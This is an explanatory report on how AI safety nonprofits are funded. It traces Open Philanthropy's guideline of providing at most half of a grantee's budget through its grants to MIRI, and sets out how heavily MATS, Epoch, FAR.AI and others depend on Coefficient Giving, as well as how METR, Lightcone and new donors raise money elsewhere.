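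A funder that wants the pressure of a cap without the initial damage can start by providing most of the budget and announce that its share will decline. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, it might give $1.8 million in the first year, then $1.5 million, $1.3 million, $1.1 million and $0.9 million. Its share falls from 90 to 45 per cent, and over the five years it provides 66 per cent of the money. If the rest comes from small donors, public support is 36 per cent, enough to pass the one-third test. If those donors don't give enough, the funder must either abandon its schedule or let a charity it thinks well of shrink.

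## How did the guideline work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. Until about 2022 it worked mainly on the theory of how to make very capable AI systems safe. Open Philanthropy awarded it five grants totalling about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020. Open Philanthropy explicitly tied one of these grants, made in 2017, to half of MIRI's budget, and both organisations published the terms.

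### The 2016 grant

In 2016 MIRI was spending a little under $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to judge, so it asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's best recent work. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. But it was unsure of this, and it gave MIRI credit for explaining the dangers of advanced AI when few others did.

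Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend a grant of anywhere from nothing to $1.5 million a year, the amount that would have let MIRI hire as fast as it could. They settled on $500,000, mainly to signal that they saw real value in MIRI without fully endorsing it.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 because it doubted the research, not because of a cap at half of MIRI's income. MIRI expected $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources that year, so even a grant of $1.5 million would have been only 43 to 48 per cent of its income.

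At first, other donors seemed to be giving less. MIRI's autumn fundraiser raised $589,316, about $160,000 short of its target. In its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI wondered whether its supporters were waiting until December to give or drifting away. They were mostly waiting, and MIRI reached the target by 22 December. According to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, donations from everyone except Open Philanthropy rose from about $1.58 million in 2015 to $1.78 million in 2016.

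### Half of a conservative estimate

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the increase. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so people were less likely to mistake a large one for a special endorsement of MIRI. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research overall but was now "aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget".

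MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* reports a grant of $1.25 million a year. This was half of the conservative estimate MIRI had given Open Philanthropy of what it could usefully spend in 2018–2020, so the estimate must have been $2.5 million a year. The increase depended on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more later if MIRI could spend more, if the extra work seemed valuable enough, and if MIRI raised enough outside money to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half.

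MIRI wrote that Open Philanthropy preferred not to provide more than half of a grantee's budget, to help funders coordinate and to keep grantees independent. This is a grantee's summary of its funder's thinking, and the sentence MIRI quoted in support, from Muehlhauser's post, mentions only the danger of fragile funding. Still, MIRI's summary suggests that at least one grantee had heard both kinds of reason for the rule.

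The grant partly resembled splitting, since Open Philanthropy promised a fixed sum in advance. But the sum was a share of MIRI's whole budget, not of its funding gap, and it came with a condition about other donors. Once MIRI had met the condition, another outside dollar added only one dollar to its budget, unless it helped persuade Open Philanthropy to raise the grant.

MIRI met the condition easily. Its December 2017 fundraiser alone brought in $2.5 million from 358 donors, twice the highest of its three targets, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). About two thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. The condition may have encouraged MIRI to ask for more, but cryptocurrency prices were high, and donors might have given as much without the condition.

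The grant may have softened MIRI's fundraising appeal a little. MIRI (2017) told long-time supporters that, with its finances more secure, that year might be a better one than usual to fund other projects, but added that it didn't know of a better use for extra money than MIRI.

The conservative estimate soon looked too low. In December 2017 MIRI forecast a budget of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. MIRI (2018) reported that it then had more money than expected, recruited more widely, and reached the 2019 figure a year early. The amount an organisation "can use" depends partly on what it has already received, so half of that amount changes as funding arrives.

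Open Philanthropy didn't immediately increase its funding in line with MIRI's budget. In 2018 it paid the agreed $1.25 million, plus $150,000 for a separate programme to retrain people for AI safety work. Half of MIRI's actual spending that year was about $1.83 million, $430,000 more than Open Philanthropy gave. Other donors had given enough to allow a larger grant under the cap, so the cap didn't limit Open Philanthropy's giving.

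### When a committee set the amount

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it decided the size of its grants to several large effective altruism organisations, including MIRI. A small committee of staff and outside advisers discussed the organisations, and each member voted on how much of a set budget to give each one and how much, if any, to save. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

*Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that Open Philanthropy's staff had struggled to find the right size for these grants and felt they were not overseeing the grantees closely enough "given how much of their funding we're providing". The committee was partly a response to the grantees' dependence, but it added people to check on them rather than reducing the funder's share. Open Philanthropy disbanded it in February 2022.

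The committee's first grant to MIRI was $2,112,500 over two years. Together with the last payment from the 2017 grant, it raised Open Philanthropy's support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, according to MIRI (2019). That November Open Philanthropy added $540,000, bringing the grant to $2,652,500. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* attributes the grant's size to the committee's combined judgments and gives no target share of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2020 grant, by far the largest at $7,703,750 over two years, does the same.

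MIRI (2020) calculated that the new money, together with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. The table uses the tax filings to compare Open Philanthropy's support with MIRI's spending and with the total it received from donors.

| Period | From Open Philanthropy | MIRI's spending | Share of spending | All donations | Share of donations |
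|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50m | $1.76m | 28% | $2.28m | 22% |
| 2017 | $1.25m | $2.12m | 59% | $5.85m | 21% |
| 2018 | $1.40m | $3.66m | 38% | $5.52m | 25% |
| 2019 | $2.31m–$2.85m | $6.05m | 38–47% | $4.55m | 51–63% |
| 2020–21 | $8.76m | $14.52m | 60% | $33.40m | 26% |

The range for 2019 depends on whether Open Philanthropy paid the extra $540,000 that year. It probably did, since MIRI's account of the money due in 2020 doesn't include it.

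Whether Open Philanthropy went over half often depends on which of the two measures is used. In 2017 it paid for 59 per cent of MIRI's spending but supplied only 21 per cent of its donations, because MIRI saved most of what it raised. In 2020 and 2021 two very large gifts from other donors lowered Open Philanthropy's share of donations after it had committed its money. Over all six years, it provided about 52 per cent of what MIRI spent and 29 per cent of what donors gave.

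The answer for 2020 also depends on who counts as the funder. Of the $7.7 million, about $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had partnered with Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists its own part as $6,243,750. If the rest of the 2019 grant was also Good Ventures' money, its total for the two years was $7.3 million, almost exactly half of the budgets MIRI had predicted. The committee may have meant to keep Good Ventures at half and use Delo's money for the rest. It could equally be a coincidence, since the total was an average of several people's votes. Open Philanthropy later abandoned the partnership, and other funders covered Delo's part of the grant.

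Outside giving fell as the committee's grants grew. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $4.1 million in 2018 and between $1.7 million and $2.2 million in 2019. The December 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 against a target of $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists many possible causes, including lower cryptocurrency prices, changes in tax law, fewer matching offers, and MIRI's policy of keeping much of its research private. MIRI also thought some donors might see less value in an extra gift now that its budget was much larger. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for that larger budget, so this last explanation is close to crowding out. But outside giving had more than doubled in 2017, the year of the first big grant, so it didn't always fall when Open Philanthropy gave more.

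A strict cap would have forced Open Philanthropy to give less when outside giving fell. Instead, it awarded its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020, two months after the disappointing fundraiser. This is good evidence that half was not a firm ceiling, at least for the funders as a group. But we can't infer much from it about what the guideline cost MIRI, because in the years when Open Philanthropy gave less than half, its doubts about the research could explain the smaller grants as well as the guideline could.

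### After the last grant

The 2020 grant was Open Philanthropy's last to MIRI. In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years and the rest from 2025. Vitalik Buterin gave another $4.4 million. At the end of 2021 MIRI had net assets of $29.6 million, enough to cover more than four years of spending at that year's rate.

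MIRI then ran no fundraiser until the end of 2025. In 2016 its director, Nate Soares, had told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves. After 2021 MIRI acted much as he had described, although its budget was larger. MIRI (2024) said that it had also scaled back its research ambitions. Donations fell to about $600,000 in 2024, or 9 per cent of its spending. According to MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*, it spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024.

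During these years MIRI moved away from technical research and began campaigning against the race to build superintelligent AI. It could afford to do this without its former main funder largely because of two cryptocurrency gifts in 2021. A cap on the funder's share of its budget had little to do with it. Without those gifts, and with the same spending and other fundraising, MIRI would have used up its reserves by 2024. It would presumably have started asking for money sooner or cut its staff.

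By late 2025, the institute needed donors again. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, enough for two years at its projected budget of $8 million a year, so it set a target of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, nearly $1.3 million of it on or after Christmas Day. With the Survival and Flourishing Fund's match, MIRI raised about $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the target. More than half of the donors were new to MIRI, but returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money.

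Soon after the anonymous $2.9 million gift of January 2026 covered the shortfall, MIRI received $10 million from Moskovitz, whose money had probably paid for most of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants. He gave the money personally, and MIRI mentioned no condition about other donors. His gift was about 61 per cent of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised from the fundraiser and the two gifts together. If MIRI spends $8 million a year and spreads the gift over three years, it will cover about 42 per cent of MIRI's costs.

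## How do AI safety organisations raise the rest of their budgets now?

Several well-known AI safety organisations have very little left to raise, because Coefficient supplies nearly all of their donations. Others get nothing from Coefficient, either because it won't fund them or because they avoid its money. Few organisations publish Coefficient's share of their income, but some list their donations in enough detail for readers to calculate it.

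MATS runs research programmes that prepare people for careers in AI safety. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, it received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, of which $20.0 million came from Coefficient or Good Ventures. Their share was lower in 2024, at 65 per cent. But MATS also received $1.5 million that year from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that housed it before it became independent. If that money originally came from Coefficient too, the share was 89 per cent.

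Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Coefficient provided 86 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and 98 per cent in 2026. Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower, because Epoch also earns money from contracts with AI companies, investment firms and government agencies.

An organisation can name several funders and still depend heavily on one. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 and named five principal supporters, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences. It argued that diversified funding would help it stay independent and cope with changes in the funding environment. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026) lists a single Coefficient grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025. If the announced total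 included this grant and was below $40 million, Coefficient supplied between 72 and 96 per cent of it.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts Coefficient's part at over £20 million, or at least 44 per cent. The true share is probably much higher. The other donors listed individually gave at most about £10.6 million in total, based on the top of each donor's bracket. That leaves about £14 million, some of which also came from Coefficient unless small donors and the anonymous donors grouped together gave all of it.

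| Organisation | Money counted | Share from Coefficient or Good Ventures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Listed gifts in 2026, $26.7m | 98% | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | Listed gifts in 2025, $10.0m | 86% | Epoch AI |
| MATS | Cash donations in 2025, $20.9m | 96% | MATS |
| MATS | Cash donations in 2024, $6.2m | 65–89% | MATS |
| FAR.AI | Commitments in 2025, over $30m | probably 72–96% | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*; Longterm Wiki |
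| 80,000 Hours | All donations to January 2026, £45m | at least 44% | 80,000 Hours |
| BlueDot Impact | All money raised to September 2026, $71m | at least 36% | BlueDot's chief executive |

The rows cover different periods and kinds of income, so they don't rank the organisations by dependence. A large multi-year grant can also make one year's share look higher than usual.

MATS's records also show how an organisation with one main funder might pass the public support test. About $15.5 million of the $20.0 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both are public charities that manage donor-advised funds, so this money would generally count in full. Only the $4.6 million from Good Ventures' own foundation would normally be subject to the 2 per cent limit.

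### When Coefficient pays for nearly everything

Most of these figures would have been impossible if the main funder had strictly limited itself to half of each organisation's budget. Other donors gave MATS about $880,000 in 2025, so under that limit it would have had about $1.76 million instead of $20.9 million.

Coefficient's larger recent grants would be just as hard to match. According to Coefficient Giving, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research. To keep Coefficient at half of its budget, Redwood would need roughly another $35 million a year from other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its grantees in 2026.

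Coefficient gives so much now partly because it expects other donors to arrive later. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to be large enough to use the new money well when it comes. It is betting that other donors will then take over some of the cost of this growth. MATS is a discouraging precedent. In 2019 Coefficient made its first grant, of $250,000, to the programme that became MATS, which students were then running as a side project, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The programme has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, but after six years of growth, other donors still supplied less than a tenth of its donations in 2025.

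An organisation in this position may stop asking the public for money. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, wrote in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it was not fundraising, although its yearly costs had risen from $3.15 million in 2020 to $10.38 million in 2024. Because it was not fundraising, it considered not publishing a review. It then decided on a minimal one, and warned readers that the short format made it more positive than it would otherwise have been.

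In 2013, GiveWell had similarly worried that relying on Good Ventures would weaken its accountability to ordinary donors. The 80,000 Hours example fits that worry fairly well, but it is mild evidence, since the organisation did publish the review and did not give Coefficient's support as its reason for not raising money.

Coefficient's plans can also change faster than a grantee can build up other income. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September it expected to give nearly three times as much as in 2025. An organisation that spent the spring looking for other donors because it assumed Coefficient's budget would stay flat might have done better to send Coefficient a more ambitious proposal. If Coefficient had instead given less than expected, the organisations in the table would have had few other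 donors to turn to.

### Organisations that avoid the money

METR measures what advanced AI agents can do and assesses the risks they pose, often with access from AI companies. Its funder list includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute, several individuals and two pooled funds. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears on the list, although METR says it has many other supporters.

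In 2024 Habryka wrote that METR and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group METR split off from, had mostly been trying to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. He guessed that both could otherwise have got it. He said ARC's conflict of interest involved its founder, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. He also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC, directly or indirectly, in 2022, which suggested the conflict could be overcome.

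The public record makes his account plausible for METR. Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR, and METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR has assessed both companies, so critics could have questioned its judgement if Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, had also paid for its work. Karnofsky has since left Open Philanthropy, and Cotra now works at METR.

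METR's published policies, however, cover money from AI companies, not from Coefficient, and it hasn't publicly confirmed that it turns down Coefficient's grants. Habryka's claim about METR is consistent with its funder list, but the only direct evidence for it is his own statement. There is less evidence for his claim about ARC.

METR has tried limiting one group of donors to a share of its budget. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would take donations from employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since replaced this limit with a complete ban. According to its *Why donate?*, it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. If the worry is a conflict of interest, a ban makes more sense than a limit, because critics could doubt an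 assessment even if the company's employees had paid for only a tenth of it.

Epoch, by contrast, accepts contracts from the companies it studies. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it asks for full editorial independence over anything it will publish. These contracts give it a source of money besides Coefficient, but METR would probably consider them too compromising. An organisation that wants to depend less on a foundation has to consider how the replacement money would affect its reputation.

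METR's caution slows its growth. Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, because it competes with AI companies for researchers and their pay had risen steeply. Habryka argued that METR and ARC had also taken a large part of the money that did not come from Open Philanthropy, leaving less for groups that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund. His own organisation was one of these, so he had a stake in the argument, but it is sound if the supply of other money is small. It applies equally to a cap, because every capped organisation has to turn to the same few donors.

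### Raising everything elsewhere

Lightcone Infrastructure has to raise its whole budget elsewhere because the largest funder declines to support its work at all. In Lightcone's appeal for 2026, Habryka wrote that it needed about $2 million to carry on as before and would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. It had less than a month's funding in the bank. He attributed the lack of grants to political and reputational constraints on funders, not to doubts about Lightcone's work. A year earlier, Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had assessed Lightcone, wrote that Good Ventures stopped funding the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew its support. Rose thought that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options for giving.

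Lightcone's net spending in 2025 was about $3.1 million, and donations almost exactly covered it. The total included two yearly $1 million interest payments on Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, because Lightcone had put off the 2024 payment. Renting out the venue brought in about $3.2 million, which covered most of the venue's $3.6 million in costs. This income doesn't depend on any foundation's approval, but it couldn't pay for much besides the venue.

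Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for the rest of its budget, and at one point had raised $1,458,355 from 69 supporters on the donation site Every.org. The average was about $21,000 per supporter, so the appeal relied heavily on rich people. An organisation without Lightcone's network of programmers and investors would struggle to copy it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also agreed to add 25 cents for each dollar given, on up to $2.6 million of donations. Lightcone would receive only half of this match, or at most $325,000, because the other half went towards repaying an earlier advance. Tallinn and an associated company had provided $1.7 million to help Lightcone settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate over money it had accepted from FTX. In return, Tallinn was to withhold half of the money later recommended for Lightcone until the total withheld reached $1.29 million, and he was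 still doing so three years after FTX collapsed.

Lightcone had trouble replacing Coefficient's funding even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund liked its work. About half of the people who recommend grants for the fund usually have to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. In a small field, an organisation seeking a second funder often has to look among people it already knows. Coefficient has such ties too. Berger disclosed that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.

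Few figures exist for the staff time this fundraising takes, but Lightcone's appeal was almost 15,000 words long. If Lightcone raised only the minimum, it planned to mortgage a property next to Lighthaven. The mortgage would take a few staff weeks to arrange, cost around $70,000 a year in interest and reduce the venue's income by another $30,000 to $50,000 a year. Funders also spend time finding other donors, and Coefficient's partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025.

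Reserves could make such appeals less urgent, as they did for MIRI after 2021. Epoch invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio, so that it will have more to spend if AI advances quickly, when its work would matter most. But a crash in those shares would shrink both its reserve and the fortunes of many potential donors.

Forethought, which researches how society should prepare for very advanced AI, has appealed to the public for money with Coefficient's help. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser*, Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, have evaluated and endorsed it and are recommending it to donors they know. *Forethought has room for more funding* adds that it might want to hire more people than it could then afford. Coefficient's endorsement may help Forethought with other donors, but it doesn't guarantee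 donations.

### Muehlhauser's case for other funders

Open Philanthropy had already been making many such introductions. In late 2024 Muehlhauser, who by then led its work on AI governance and policy, wrote that it regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on global catastrophic risks. In the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to organisations in the field, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. These donors declined most of its recommendations, but he said together they often gave enough to fund the organisations it had in mind.

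He argued that some organisations can do more good if most or all of their money comes from funders other than Open Philanthropy. Local funders are often more appropriate for policy groups outside the United States. An organisation may also want to avoid Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies or other grantees, which would describe METR's situation well. Other funders can also sometimes act faster or have fewer restrictions on what they can pay for. Their speed advantage may be smaller now, since Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after their first conversation.

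These reasons are different from Muehlhauser's worry in 2017 about fragile funding. A policy group in Brussels that gets 30 per cent of its money from an American foundation isn't especially fragile, but its opponents can still present it as foreign, and capping the foundation's share at half the budget wouldn't help. A group that got 90 per cent of its budget from a suitable local foundation would avoid that criticism but be very fragile.

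The most disputed example was policy work aimed at American conservatives. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. He didn't think this should discourage people from starting such groups. His team had searched for years and found only a few that it thought promising enough, while other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them.

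Habryka disagreed, arguing that if the largest funder is closed to a group and the others decline most of what Open Philanthropy sends them, the group's chances are worse and its founders have a strong incentive to work on something else. Muehlhauser replied that his team had consistently been able to find money for this work. Both could be right about what they had seen. If capable people heard that the main funder wasn't interested and never applied, that would also produce a shortage of good proposals. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider some of this work.

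One reader sensibly concluded from the exchange that a donor may choose not to pay for things that conflict with its values, but should be fairly open about what it won't support when a field depends on it heavily. Someone who knows that a subject has no large funder might take a well-paid job and donate to it instead of trying to work on it directly.

### A cap or a preference?

From outside, a capped grant and an unenthusiastic grant can look the same, because the organisation is short of money in both cases. They differ in what happens when other donors give more:

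| Situation | Example | Likely effect of another outside dollar on Coefficient's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient limits its share | MIRI's grant in 2017 | may raise it |
| The grantee limits Coefficient's share | unnamed grantees that Open Philanthropy described in 2025 | may raise it |
| The grantee avoids Coefficient's money | METR, by Habryka's account | none |
| Coefficient declines the work | Lightcone | none |
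| Coefficient supplies nearly everything | MATS, Epoch | none, or lowers it |

MIRI's 2017 grant is still the best-documented case of Open Philanthropy imposing a limit on its funding of an AI safety organisation. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money from one source, which is harder to reconcile with the recent figures. Epoch and MATS may not be among those grantees, or they may have wanted more varied funding and failed to find it.

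There is more evidence that Coefficient's and Good Ventures' preferences have affected budgets. Lightcone came within weeks of running out of money, which it blamed on constraints its former funders faced, not on a cap. One informal estimate was that organisations Good Ventures wouldn't support had access to around a quarter of philanthropic money. It also suggested that in one Survival and Flourishing Fund round, these organisations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as others to get a grant. Both numbers are guesses, but a gap of that size would affect an organisation much more than a cap that Coefficient often ignores.

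A cap could still be doing unrecorded harm. A grantee may not know what limited its grant, and a project that never started because it couldn't raise the other half of its budget wouldn't publish an appeal. Muehlhauser warned that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined to fund someone were wrong. Often his colleagues thought the work was good but had other priorities that quarter. In 2024, for example, Habryka guessed, very tentatively, that Redwood could not get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried. Two years later Coefficient was giving Redwood one of the largest grants in the field.

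### What newer donors have changed

Other funders' giving is growing faster than Coefficient's. Manifund estimates that Longview will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025, and that Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, will give $100 million, up from $30 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in this area in 2025, may give $250 million. Together the three would provide $700 million, up from $90 million. These estimates are rough, and Manifund calculated Longview's by doubling its growth in the first half of the year.

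Some organisations cannot use this money. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so METR would have difficulty accepting its grants while assessing OpenAI's models. Much of the other money people expect would come from employees who own shares in AI companies, and METR already refuses donations from those at the frontier companies. New wealth from the AI industry could therefore make most organisations less dependent on Coefficient but do little for those that monitor the industry.

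Coefficient's own funding is also coming from a wider range of donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about a fifth of its total of over $1 billion for all causes. In 2024 Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser denied this. The 2025 figure doesn't settle their disagreement, because Habryka's estimate excluded money that the other donors would have given anyway.

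Moskovitz has started giving through funds that grantees once used as alternatives to him. His money makes up nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and raised the round well above the amount the fund had expected to give that year. Because Coefficient and the fund now both draw on his fortune, they are no longer fully separate sources of support for a grantee, although different people decide on the grants.

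Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that Moskovitz planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone's new platform. Tallinn offered $10 million on the condition that others put in $10 million, and the other tentative commitments, including Moskovitz's, came to about $14 million. If all the money arrived, Tallinn would provide about 41 per cent of the round and Moskovitz about 21 per cent.

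On the platform, each funder ranks the projects they would like to support and says how much each project should get. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million in the round and Moskovitz has $5 million, and both want a project to have at least $90,000. Tallinn pays $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If Moskovitz thinks the project should have $120,000, he pays the last $30,000 alone.

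This is the fair share that Karnofsky described in 2021, applied project by project. It also deals with some of the problems of waiting, because funders can see how a cost would be split before they commit and can respond when another funder changes a budget or a ranking. The round closes only when everyone approves the result. The platform makes it easy to split a cost honestly, but a funder can still gain by hiding an interest in a project. If Tallinn left the project in the example off his list, Moskovitz would pay for all of it, and Tallinn would have $60,000 more for something else.

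It also takes less of a funder's time than running a foundation would. Habryka estimates that a round could take two or three hours for funders who bring their own adviser, about ten hours for those who need to decide which of the platform's evaluators to trust, and about 50 hours for those who want to choose the projects themselves. The evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3 per cent.

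Smaller donors have had some influence by funding organisations before Coefficient was ready to. *Regranting in 2026*, a post from Manifund, describes how four people with small grant budgets gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if the grants had bought shares, its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all such grants. But grants don't buy shares, and Coefficient might have funded Resolution just as generously if Timaeus had never existed. Still, someone had to pay for Timaeus's first year, which took only $143,000.
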